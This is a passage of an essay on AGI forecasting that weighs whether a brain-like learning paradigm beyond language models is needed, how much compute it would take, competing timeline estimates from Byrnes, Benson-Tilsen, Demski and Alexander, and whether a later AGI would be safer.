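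The size of the genome sets only a loose limit on how complex the brain's design can be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold 750 megabytes at two bits each. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses (connections between neurons), so the brain must grow by general rules and learn the rest. But it is far more than the few hundred lines of code that can train a neural network. A commenter suggested that the brain might combine 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so a single all-or-nothing trick would be surprising. Another commenter answered that copying a finished design differs from developing it. Engineers improved the steam engine through many working versions, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in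 place. This explains why brain researchers could have little to show shortly before they succeed, but it doesn't reduce the number of pieces they need.

Byrnes also points out that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which he takes as a sign that the design is simple. It may equally mean that a larger copy of the same learner can do very different things. AI companies are betting on this when they build larger models.

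Byrnes claims only that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform. He has held this view for years, although he has since added a warning to *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) that he wrote it early in his study of neuroscience and made mistakes. He accepts that evolution has tuned the wiring and the settings of the learning method, but thinks a small team could find good enough values by trial and error. His argument doesn't need perfect uniformity. If the cortex used five related learning methods instead of one, researchers would have more to discover, but they could still discover it.

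### Whether deep learning already does what the cortex does

The premise most open to dispute is that nobody knows how the cortex learns. In June 2026 O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the Astera Institute and the University of California, Davis, announced that he knew how it learns. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026), he argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train language models. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Since the 1980s, many scientists have thought that brains could not do this.

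In O'Reilly's account, a patch of cortex first settles into a prediction of what will happen next. About a tenth of a second later, a burst of signals through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, makes the same patch represent what actually happened. Each synapse then adjusts according to how the activity changed between the two moments, so the brain needs no separate cells to represent the error. An experiment by Jang and colleagues supports this. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons for a fifth of a second at a time. The connection grew stronger when the rate rose halfway through from 25 to 50 pulses per second, and weaker when it fell from 50 to 25. A steady rate of 25 or 50 had no lasting effect, although the traditional theory that neurons strengthen their connection by being active together predicts the most strengthening at a steady 50.

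The experiment is good evidence about a synapse, but the theory as a whole is far from settled. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), published two months later, describes networks with separate error neurons and reports competitive results on tasks that unfold over time. O'Reilly thinks the brain is too interconnected for such a separation. His simulations learn a range of tasks from cognitive psychology, but that falls far short of Byrnes's test, which is running a company. So Byrnes's premise still holds, but it would be more accurate to say that nobody has a theory that works well enough to convince the rest of the field.

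If O'Reilly is right, the cortex and language models have more in common than Byrnes supposes. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quoted Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter suspected that people overlook this because deep learning doesn't look like the elegant secret they hoped for. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that many scientists think the biological details may not matter, because artificial networks produce humanlike output even though their "neurons" are crude and their training is nothing like a childhood.

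Byrnes sees too many differences between brains and language models to accept this. Brains keep learning, they plan with a model of the world, they do not imitate as language models do, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Backpropagation is only a way to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. Two systems could both use it and still differ in what they predict, what they remember and how they choose actions. So even if O'Reilly's theory is correct, most of the method Byrnes thinks is missing could remain undiscovered.

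The same commenter also noted that several alternatives to the transformer, among them RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match its performance without substantially beating it. That suggests a shared limit, with most of the gains coming from scale. But another reader replied that the limit could come from the overall approach. All these designs learn to predict text, from much the same data, by backpropagation. Their similar scores suggest that changing the network's internal layout does not help much, but they are little evidence about a system that learns in another way.

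A commenter who had built computer models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought Byrnes was looking at the wrong part of the brain. To this commenter, the cortex seemed to do roughly what a transformer does, building a huge predictive model of the world, while language models lacked anything like the structures beneath it. On this view, AGI would probably be a language model with "extra stuff stapled to" it. Byrnes was sceptical when another reader raised a similar possibility. He said the other parts of the brain are either irrelevant to language models or do things that AI researchers already know about and use wherever they help, such as learning from feedback loops.

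This reply is too quick. Researchers also knew about reinforcement learning for decades before RLVR made it a major part of training language models. Most of the work may be in getting from knowing that a technique exists to knowing how to make it work at scale.

### How much computation a brain needs

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to reach human level with about 1,000 times less training computation than companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, from that year, took about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations to train, so his estimate comes to about 2×10^22. A commenter estimated the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3×10^23 operations and said it would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. The table applies the same price per operation to the other figures.

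| | Operations | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | $13 million |
| A human lifetime, by the commenter's estimate | 3×10^23 | $200,000 |
| Twenty years of a human brain, at Byrnes's upper limit | 6×10^22 | $40,000 |
| Training human-level AI, by Byrnes's estimate | 2×10^22 | $13,000 |

Byrnes derived the upper limit in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. If each signal does the work of one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most 10^14 operations per second. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform 8.3×10^13. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a program need not copy the behaviour of cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more to simulate every transistor in a pocket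 calculator doing the same multiplication.

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such card could run human-level AI at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years refining the method. That estimate covers only running a finished system. For training, he notes that a person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so training a brain takes only 20 times as much computation as a year of its work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

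At the speed Byrnes quotes, a single RTX 4090 graphics card would take more than seven years to perform 2×10^22 operations, though lower-precision arithmetic or an even more efficient method would shorten this. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the chips that many data centres use for AI, which would take a little over three weeks at full speed.

All these figures could be badly wrong. Byrnes started from Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, which allowed for ten times as many signals and up to 100 operations for each. Those assumptions would raise the limit a thousandfold. In one study, it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron. Byrnes replies that most of this behaviour probably does nothing useful. Similarly, engineers have a 22-parameter model of a transistor,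 but a computer depends only on whether the transistor is on or off.

Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stored at most 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the 24 gigabytes an RTX 4090 holds, but he kept his overall estimate. Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing power of brains, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of memory. A commenter on the 2023 post added that a card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse, so a card imitating them would spend much of its time idle.

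Byrnes's own main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and will compensate with bigger computers. The first human-level AI of the new kind would then need a data centre, even though a brain does not. He might also be underestimating the computation needed, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop the brain's starting point, and researchers may have to repeat part of that search.

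The estimate is therefore not reliable enough to support the claim about one graphics card. It is much safer to claim that many companies could now afford the computation needed for training. That would be true even if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of 1,000, because training would then take as much computation as GPT-4 did in 2022.

### Whether people really learn from less data

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) writes that one definition of intelligence is sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. He doubts that AI has improved much by that standard in recent years and thinks companies have mainly supplied wider and better data. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of human play, then needed the equivalent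 of 13,300 years of practice to become an expert at the video game StarCraft II.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that such comparisons mostly reflect what people have already learned, rather than a far better learning method in the brain. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game. People took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the normal game. A learning program that had never relied on such cues was largely unaffected when the researchers removed most of them.

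The post also attributes the brain's data efficiency to its size, since larger networks generally need less data to reach a given performance. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models. A Tesla's onboard computer has room for only about 32 billion parameters, which may be part of why it needs billions of miles of driving data.

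The post concedes that language models lack one important method, the model-based reinforcement learning that Byrnes expects AGI to use. An AI with a learned model of the world can practise by predicting the results of its actions. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned this way to find diamonds in Minecraft, using 2,500 hours of recorded human play and without playing the real game during training. EfficientZero V2 beat a human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each. It did very badly on some games that require patient exploration, scoring 100 points on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000.

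All that imagined practice uses a lot of computation, as do most other ways of learning more from less data. The post concludes that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can supply. It allows for exceptions. In one experiment, a language model trained first on patterns from simple artificial grids then learned ordinary text about 1.5 times faster, which saved both data and computation.

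Byrnes replied that his estimate comes from his view of what the brain computes and was never based mainly on sample efficiency. He also offered a fairer comparison, in which an existing general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then has 30 hours of driving lessons. He is confident that it would not drive like a person, because if any known program could do this, car companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. The post's author accepted that a few algorithmic ideas were missing, but gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. It would need over 1,000 times more memory than a Tesla has, which would explain why no company has tried.

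Byrnes's strongest evidence concerns blind and deafblind people. The post estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. If this visual data explained why children need so few words, people who have never seen should be much less capable, and they aren't. This weakens the explanation based on rich sensory data, but not those based on brain size and evolved starting points, which blind people share.

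Byrnes admits that the story that the brain is an insanely large language model "hangs together", though he doesn't believe it. He and the post's author agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both think that model-based reinforcement learning is the main thing missing. They disagree about whether it requires a discovery or only scaling up known methods, and about how much computation it will need. Researchers could test the second point without building AGI by measuring how much more computation systems such as Dreamer need as their environments become more complicated.

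### Why nobody would have found it yet

One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so they should perhaps have found a far better method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but he gives a few examples of ideas that came late. People had wheels and suitcases long before they combined them, and baseball players only recently adopted the "torpedo" bat, which is thickest where it usually hits the ball. Statisticians argued confusedly about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. In 2025 Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

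The suitcase and bat examples show only that people sometimes overlook easy things. Pearl's case is a closer comparison, because thousands of researchers are looking for better learning methods. Byrnes's main answer is again the brain, which proves that at least one such method exists, but not that it is simple enough to find soon.

He looked for evidence in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he wrote in February 2026, examines the popular claim that steady improvements to the training method halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months. He thinks this is mostly an illusion. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer around 2017, and from a correction in 2022 to how developers balanced the size of a model against the amount of data. Both changes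 save more computation as models grow, so building larger models can look like continued improvement in the method. He estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the researchers' small-scale tests, the main innovations explained less than a factor of ten, and they judged that innovations they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten.

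Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model that Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He thinks the roughly 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 5 from better learning methods. He guessed at this split to see whether his view could fit the total.

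Byrnes takes the history to mean that researchers soon get close to the best that a given method can do, and that larger gains come from changing the method. If so, a new kind of AI would not need years of refinement to become efficient. He considers this weak evidence, and efficiency gains can be counted in other ways. One reader objected that fine-tuning and RLVR are efficiency gains too, because a small model trained with them can match a much larger one trained without them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such later training and finds that the computation needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Some of that fall probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which Byrnes counts as better data. A new kind of AI that learned without human examples could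 not gain efficiency in the same way.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* confirms that many past improvements helped more at larger scale. This gives Byrnes another way to explain why nobody has found a better method, since such a method might look ordinary in small experiments. But it also counts against his expectation that researchers with small models will find it, because if the advantage appears only at scale, a company with a data centre is more likely to discover it.

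### Other ideas about what is missing

The argument from the brain shows that a better method exists, but it doesn't show that people will find that method first. The other sceptics explain the gap without referring to brains. Benson-Tilsen points to creativity, and Ruthenis to connections between separate areas of competence. Wyeth, before he became less sure, pointed to the understanding that long tasks require. An AI could have any of these without learning the way the cortex does.

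*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training ordinary neural networks differently, by making them extremely large for the amount of data they receive, choosing that data very carefully, and making big adjustments to the weights at each step. On this account, the brain's advantage comes from how it trains, and companies could copy it with existing tools. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone emphasizes rewards more. He suggests that the genome supplies drives such as curiosity, which steer a child towards useful experience. Some support for this comes from Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for novelty, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari test. Byrnes thinks rewards matter greatly for what an AI will want but explain little of the difference in ability.

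Several organisations already work on AI that learns a model of the world from something other than text. They include LeCun's new company and Google DeepMind, which developed Dreamer 4. The self-driving car company Waymo also uses an AI-generated world to train its cars on billions of simulated miles, but it does this to improve its automated driver, which does not require AGI.

The Astera Institute supports research much closer to what Byrnes has in mind. O'Reilly has built his theory of the cortex into a program called Axon, which simulates neurons that communicate in pulses. His website has many example models that anyone can run in a web browser. O'Reilly wants to understand human intelligence, but if Byrnes is right, people could also use a complete theory of the cortex to build AGI. Byrnes writes that he "desperately" hopes researchers trying to understand how the cortex works will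 keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making the resulting AGI safe.

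## When a new kind of AI might arrive

Nobody knows how long researchers will take to find a better learning method. Only one of the four main sceptics of language models has forecast a long wait, though people often assume that all such sceptics expect one. Benson-Tilsen made that forecast in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Ruthenis gave his dates in *A Bear Case*, and Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*.

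| Who | Date of forecast | When AGI will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years, even odds by about 2075 |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | 5 to 15 years, "at a rough guess" |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Wyeth | 2026, after losing his bet | Very short timelines more likely than not |

Wyeth changed his estimated date because he changed his opinion of language models. In 2025 he seems to have been unsure how long the wait would be, even to within a factor of ten. Byrnes and Ruthenis are better examples, because they completely rejected language models as a path to AGI and still thought it might arrive around 2030.

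Ruthenis thought the world probably had until 2030 and perhaps until well into the 2030s, which was longer than the AI companies were saying. He didn't expect much longer because he thought few important insights were still missing. He gave no argument for that claim, and his date depends almost entirely on it.

Byrnes defends both ends of his range. To people who think it starts too early, he points out that language models did not exist at the beginning of 2018 and that GPT-4 came out five years later. Those five years included building huge data centres and training many experts, and he thinks a new paradigm would not have to wait for either. Deep learning itself was a minor field as recently as 2012. To people who think the range runs too late, he says that important problems can stay unsolved for decades and that 2050 is not very far away. He also doubts that anyone will succeed in under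 five years, given where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving.

When someone asked Byrnes about timelines again in June 2026, he gave the same range of 5 to 25 years, which moves the expected dates a year later. The two answers are consistent if he thinks a breakthrough is about equally likely in any given year. He again added that it could take less than 5 years or more than 25.

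### Estimating the wait from the age of the last breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander tried to estimate when the next paradigm would arrive without knowing anything about what it would be. He applied Lindy's law to the gap between one major advance in AI and the next. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

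If the last advance came *a* years ago, and today is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next, the chance that the next one is more than *t* years away is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1. More than *t* years remain only if that share is smaller than *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*).

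The formula equals one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait is the age of the last advance. It equals three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within a third of that age. Alexander did this calculation for the transformer and modern deep learning. The table adds two other landmarks from his list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
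|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander argues that a 25% chance within 3 to 5 years is about as soon as many people who believe in language models expect AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as deep learning still can't treat it as a distant problem.

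The rule spreads probability very widely. Applied to the transformer, it gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, and the average wait is infinite. It gives only about a 38% chance that the next such advance will come between 5 and 25 years from now, and the figure for deep learning is nearly the same. Byrnes says "probably" about that window, so he is more confident than the rule would justify, though not by much.

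Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests. Later discoveries in a field may be harder than earlier ones, but fields also tend to gain researchers, and he thinks these effects roughly cancel out. But AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do research too. He also expects less delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up. They could now give a promising new method enormous computing power almost immediately.

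The rule's biggest weakness is that its answer depends on which past advance is the right comparison. The table's medians run from 2 years to 59, and the calculation gives no way to choose between them. Alexander picked the transformer and deep learning because those are roughly where LeCun and Marcus think the field went wrong, which is reasonable in a reply to them. Byrnes expects a bigger departure from today's models than LeCun does, so a much older landmark might suit his view better.

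The rule also gives strange results when new evidence arrives. For the transformer, it gives a median date of 2035. If nothing happens for a year, the median moves to 2037, because a year has passed and the expected wait has grown by a year. This makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but a researcher who had seen good progress during that year should move the date closer.

Finally, Alexander's calculation estimates when the next big advance will come, but that may not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs several, the wait depends heavily on how many. Suppose that major ideas arrive at random, one every nine years on average. The chance of getting at least one within ten years is 67%, but the chance of at least two is 31%, and of at least three only 10%. Benson-Tilsen suggested a similar approach in 2023, building a forecast from Erlang distributions, which describe the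 wait for a given number of random events.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen thinks the first AGI will combine a set of important ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability or the universal computer. He accepts that people may already have all of these ideas, but doubts it. Progress towards the missing ones depends on a few very original thinkers, and often one insight has to come before another.

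This is why rapid growth in the field impresses Benson-Tilsen less than it does Alexander. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has argued that AGI is unusually likely in the current period because computing power for AI is growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so the world is quickly passing through the amounts of it that AGI might require. Benson-Tilsen replies in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this is valid only if every necessary ingredient is growing as fast, and original thinking about intelligence isn't. Many new researchers work on similar things, mostly scaling up and varying existing ideas, and adding people hardly speeds up discoveries that have to come in order.

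Shulman also argues that enough computing power would eventually let people find AGI by simulating evolution. Benson-Tilsen agrees in principle, but he expects the first attempts to produce "basically nothing". Making a simulated world where minds evolve would itself take new ideas, and a shortcut that saved computation might also remove whatever made real evolution so productive.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, July 2025) is a debate about Demski's estimate of a 50% to 60% chance of superintelligence by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' work at the time would produce AGI by 2030. He stressed that he was objecting to Demski's confidence. He would still have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but would have found it much less strange.

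Demski began by observing that GPT-1 wrote like a child in elementary school and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be odd for progress to stop right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from human writing, which makes the human level a natural place to stop. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument in its simple form.

His better argument was that companies had found new methods when they needed them. They added training on human feedback in 2022 and training on reasoning in 2024, or about one big change every two years. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at no more than 10% if the only change over the next five years were training runs about 570 times larger. So although he was the one defending language models, most of his probability came from methods nobody had invented yet.

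Demski compared the situation to water rising behind a dam. The water had been rising exponentially and was now several feet deep, and the top of the dam no longer looked very high. Benson-Tilsen said that the water had risen recently because another dam had opened upstream, by which he meant the use of human data, and that this dam was now fully open. There might be other dams upstream, but nobody knew how many or when they would open, so extrapolating from the recent rise made little sense.

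Near the end, Demski worked through the next few years step by step. He saw time for only one or two more big changes in training before money for larger runs ran out in about 2028. Superintelligence by 2030 would require those changes to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, unless scaling alone was enough. He lowered his estimate of its probability to about 30%.

The drop is weak evidence, since Demski had said at the start that his forecasts depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. His reasons for the drop are more useful, though one of his premises has held up poorly. In 2025 he reported that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they made basic logical errors that were only harder to spot in newer versions. He suspected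 that better training could fix this, while Benson-Tilsen considered it a sign of something missing. The mathematical results of 2026 support Demski's view, but they don't show whether models can invent new concepts.

Benson-Tilsen's final inference is also too quick. He argues that because people don't know how many ideas are missing, their forecasts should be spread out, and that a spread-out forecast puts AGI far off. Alexander also starts from ignorance, and his forecast is even more spread out, but he gets a 36% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within five years. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a figure below 4%. Benson-Tilsen gets one because he also believes that AGI needs several difficult ideas and that the companies are not working on them.

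Some readers of the dialogue thought he had emphasised the wrong weakness. In the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one argued that the clearest problem was how badly models carried out projects, such as running a vending machine business. If models became competent at this, the reader would give short timelines a probability of at least 75%. Another commenter proposed testing whether an AI could often complete messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week, with the AI asking whoever set the task to clear up ambiguities. By late 2026 models were finishing much longer software tasks than that, but mainly tidy ones with automatic checks. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

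### What remains if language models fail

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made what is probably the best objection to combining Byrnes's doubts with a short timeline. The commenter thought that people expect AGI soon only because language models have been successful. If the models turn out to be a dead end, that success is little evidence about AGI, and forecasts should return to roughly where they were. Neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's main learning method, so the commenter saw no special reason to expect that discovery in the next 5 or 10 years, and thought the failure of language models would be "a big sigh of relief".

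The critic who expected a gradual takeoff replied that computing power had just become cheap enough to matter. As much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the critic expected the price to fall to around $30,000 by 2030. If a brain-like method needs about that much, many research groups could run large numbers of full-scale experiments for the first time. Far more money and people were also going into AI research than before. The critic thought these reasons alone could not justify a probability above about 25% for AGI within ten years, and settled on about 20% if progress with language models fizzled out.

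The first commenter asked why the right comparison was a human lifetime and not the far larger evolutionary search that produced the brain's design. The critic gave some weight to both possibilities, but less to the second because evolution is so inefficient, and by then the two had little left to disagree about.

The objection works well against anyone who dismisses language models but is still confident of AGI by 2030. It works less well against Byrnes, whose range extends to 2050. He bases his belief that AGI is possible on the brain, and would hold it even if language models had never existed. But the brain's example doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, and his low-end estimate relies on how fast deep learning and language models developed. If that speed was peculiar to language models, which could learn from a huge supply of human text, it is weaker evidence of how fast a successor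 would develop.

One problem with this reply is that much of the money for AI research depends on language models continuing to improve. If they disappointed investors, many researchers could lose their jobs, and spending on computers could fall sharply. Cheap chips would survive a crash better than a large research field would. But a crash might free talented people to work on other approaches. Benson-Tilsen raised this possibility in 2023, when he gave later decades a higher chance per year than nearer ones, partly because people seemed "distracted now".

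Given these arguments, the chance of AGI within a decade is perhaps 10% to 25% even if language models don't lead to it. That is too high to count on decades of safety, though the estimate is rough and someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen about the missing ideas would give a lower one.

### Whether language models could find their successor

A new kind of AI could arrive sooner than all these estimates if language models do much of the research needed to find it. Byrnes expects them to remain tools, like Google or the software that programmers use to write code. In 2025 he polled his followers on X, who on the whole thought language models helped programming more than that software did, though a substantial minority disagreed. In June 2026 he still thought language models would always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new paradigm.

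In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the relevant research but doubted that it would more than double the pace. He argued that giving researchers more free time does not help much because most of them never have the kind of ideas that are needed. Demski thought that ideas were less scarce than the labour needed to try them. In his example, a professor has a vision of how a mind might work, and generations of graduate students spend 30 years implementing it. He therefore thought that AI could make a huge difference without being creative, just by combining the ideas in existing papers and turning them into working programs.

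Their disagreement is largely about how researchers spend their time. If half of it goes into having ideas and half into coding and experiments, AI that makes the second half ten times faster would make research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's limit. If coding and experiments take 90% of the time, the same AI would make research about five times as fast.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects much more than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks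 before 2028. If they are right, language models will either become AGI or take over the search for another kind of AI that could.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Statements from Google DeepMind are mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covered an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor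 in the company's recent gains.

The October statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because it relied on the company's internal index of capability, which had risen at a steady rate. But the two do not strictly contradict each other, since AI could help a great deal with individual models without yet changing the company's long-run trend. Both are also about improving language models, and Benson-Tilsen would say that this is the wrong work for reaching AGI, even at three times the speed.

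Byrnes's comparison with ordinary software has nevertheless become hard to accept, because a language model has settled a decades-old mathematical problem and no search engine or code editor has done that. AI research also suits language models better than founding a company does. A researcher can often test a new learning method in a small experiment and get a score within hours, so models could try thousands of variations. They would have more trouble with a method whose advantages didn't show up in small tests, or one that required a new idea about what to test.

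Byrnes has said that his estimate of 5 to 25 years assumes that research continues roughly as usual, with people doing most of the thinking. If language models can't become AGI but can help invent it more than he thinks, the new paradigm will probably arrive sooner than he expects.

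## Why a later arrival need not be a safer one

Even if language models never become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off or that the risk is low, though people who believe this about language models often conclude both. Researchers have perhaps a 10% to 25% chance of finding, within a decade, a different kind of AI that could become AGI. And a later arrival would delay any harm from AGI, but wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

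### Rao and Constantin

Byrnes's two examples of this mistake are more complicated than his summaries of them. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, compares the fear of superintelligent AI to the fear of ghosts. He argues that words such as "intelligence" and "intention" make sense only for a being that experiences a world. A child gets that experience by seeing, touching and moving around in a real place, whereas GPT-3 had only a junk-heap of internet text. He concludes that a superintelligent GPT-3 makes no more sense than a superintelligent shade of blue. He allows that an AI with a robot body might come to experience a world, and that aligning it might then be a special problem, but he thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

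Byrnes's criticism of Rao's essay is mostly fair, because Rao gives a probability for dangerous robots but hardly any argument for it. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, points out that an AI trained in a robot body could still want to crush humanity and be able to. An AI also probably doesn't need to experience anything to be dangerous, since a chess engine beats people whether or not it has experiences.

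When a reader pressed him, Rao gave a better argument. He thinks that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in dealing with the real world, and that humans are already close to the limit, which may be partly why evolution has produced nothing smarter. But evolution may have stopped there because a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and neither problem affects a data centre. If Rao is right about the limit, no AI could be much more capable than people, and it would hardly matter whether language models lead to AGI.

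Constantin's *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (2023) gave a reason to think that a long wait would also be safer. She believed that the many engineers improving neural networks would not produce an AI that pursues goals in the world. Only a few "maverick dreamer types" might do so, after years of obscure work. Such people tend to publish their ideas, so someone could find these researchers and persuade them not to promote their ideas too hard.

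Constantin writes in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stands by her earlier essay as written, and that she expects the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as ours sooner or later. She had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive or unfashionable research, but then one robotics start-up raised $675 million and another reportedly raised almost $300 million. She had also assumed that anyone with enough insight to get beyond language models would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea. Since then she has met people who seem to have the insight and want to build it anyway. She has not decided what would follow from AGI, and she says she still doesn't feel worried. But she has given up the assumptions that made it seem possible to stop AGI by talking to a few people.

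The capability that language models lack may also be what would make AGI dangerous. Constantin thought they lacked agency, the ability to pursue goals persistently. *AI doom* paraphrases her as saying that agency is what makes humans both powerful and dangerous. If she was right, whoever gives AI agency will create AGI and the danger at the same time.

### Timing and danger are separate estimates

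Someone can expect AGI later and still worry about it more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and that it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes from language models and a 60% chance if it comes from a new paradigm. A sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that language models are the route would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 54%. A believer in language models who puts that chance at 90% would get 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 33%.

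Over a short period, the order reverses. Suppose also that AGI will certainly arrive within ten years if language models lead to it, but has only a 20% chance of arriving by then if it needs a new paradigm.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that language models are the route | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | 16% | 28% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 54% | 33% |

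Two people who compare their "probability of doom" may be estimating the risk over different periods. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suspected that many people give a figure below 50% because they are thinking about the near future and don't expect superintelligence soon.

The sceptic's higher long-run figure comes entirely from the assumption that a new paradigm would be more dangerous. If the risk were 30% by either route, both people's figures would be 30%. Byrnes does think a new paradigm would be more dangerous, partly because of how such an AI would come to have goals. But he has said he would be only slightly less worried if language models were enough to produce AGI, so the difference he sees between the two routes may be much smaller than the one in the example.

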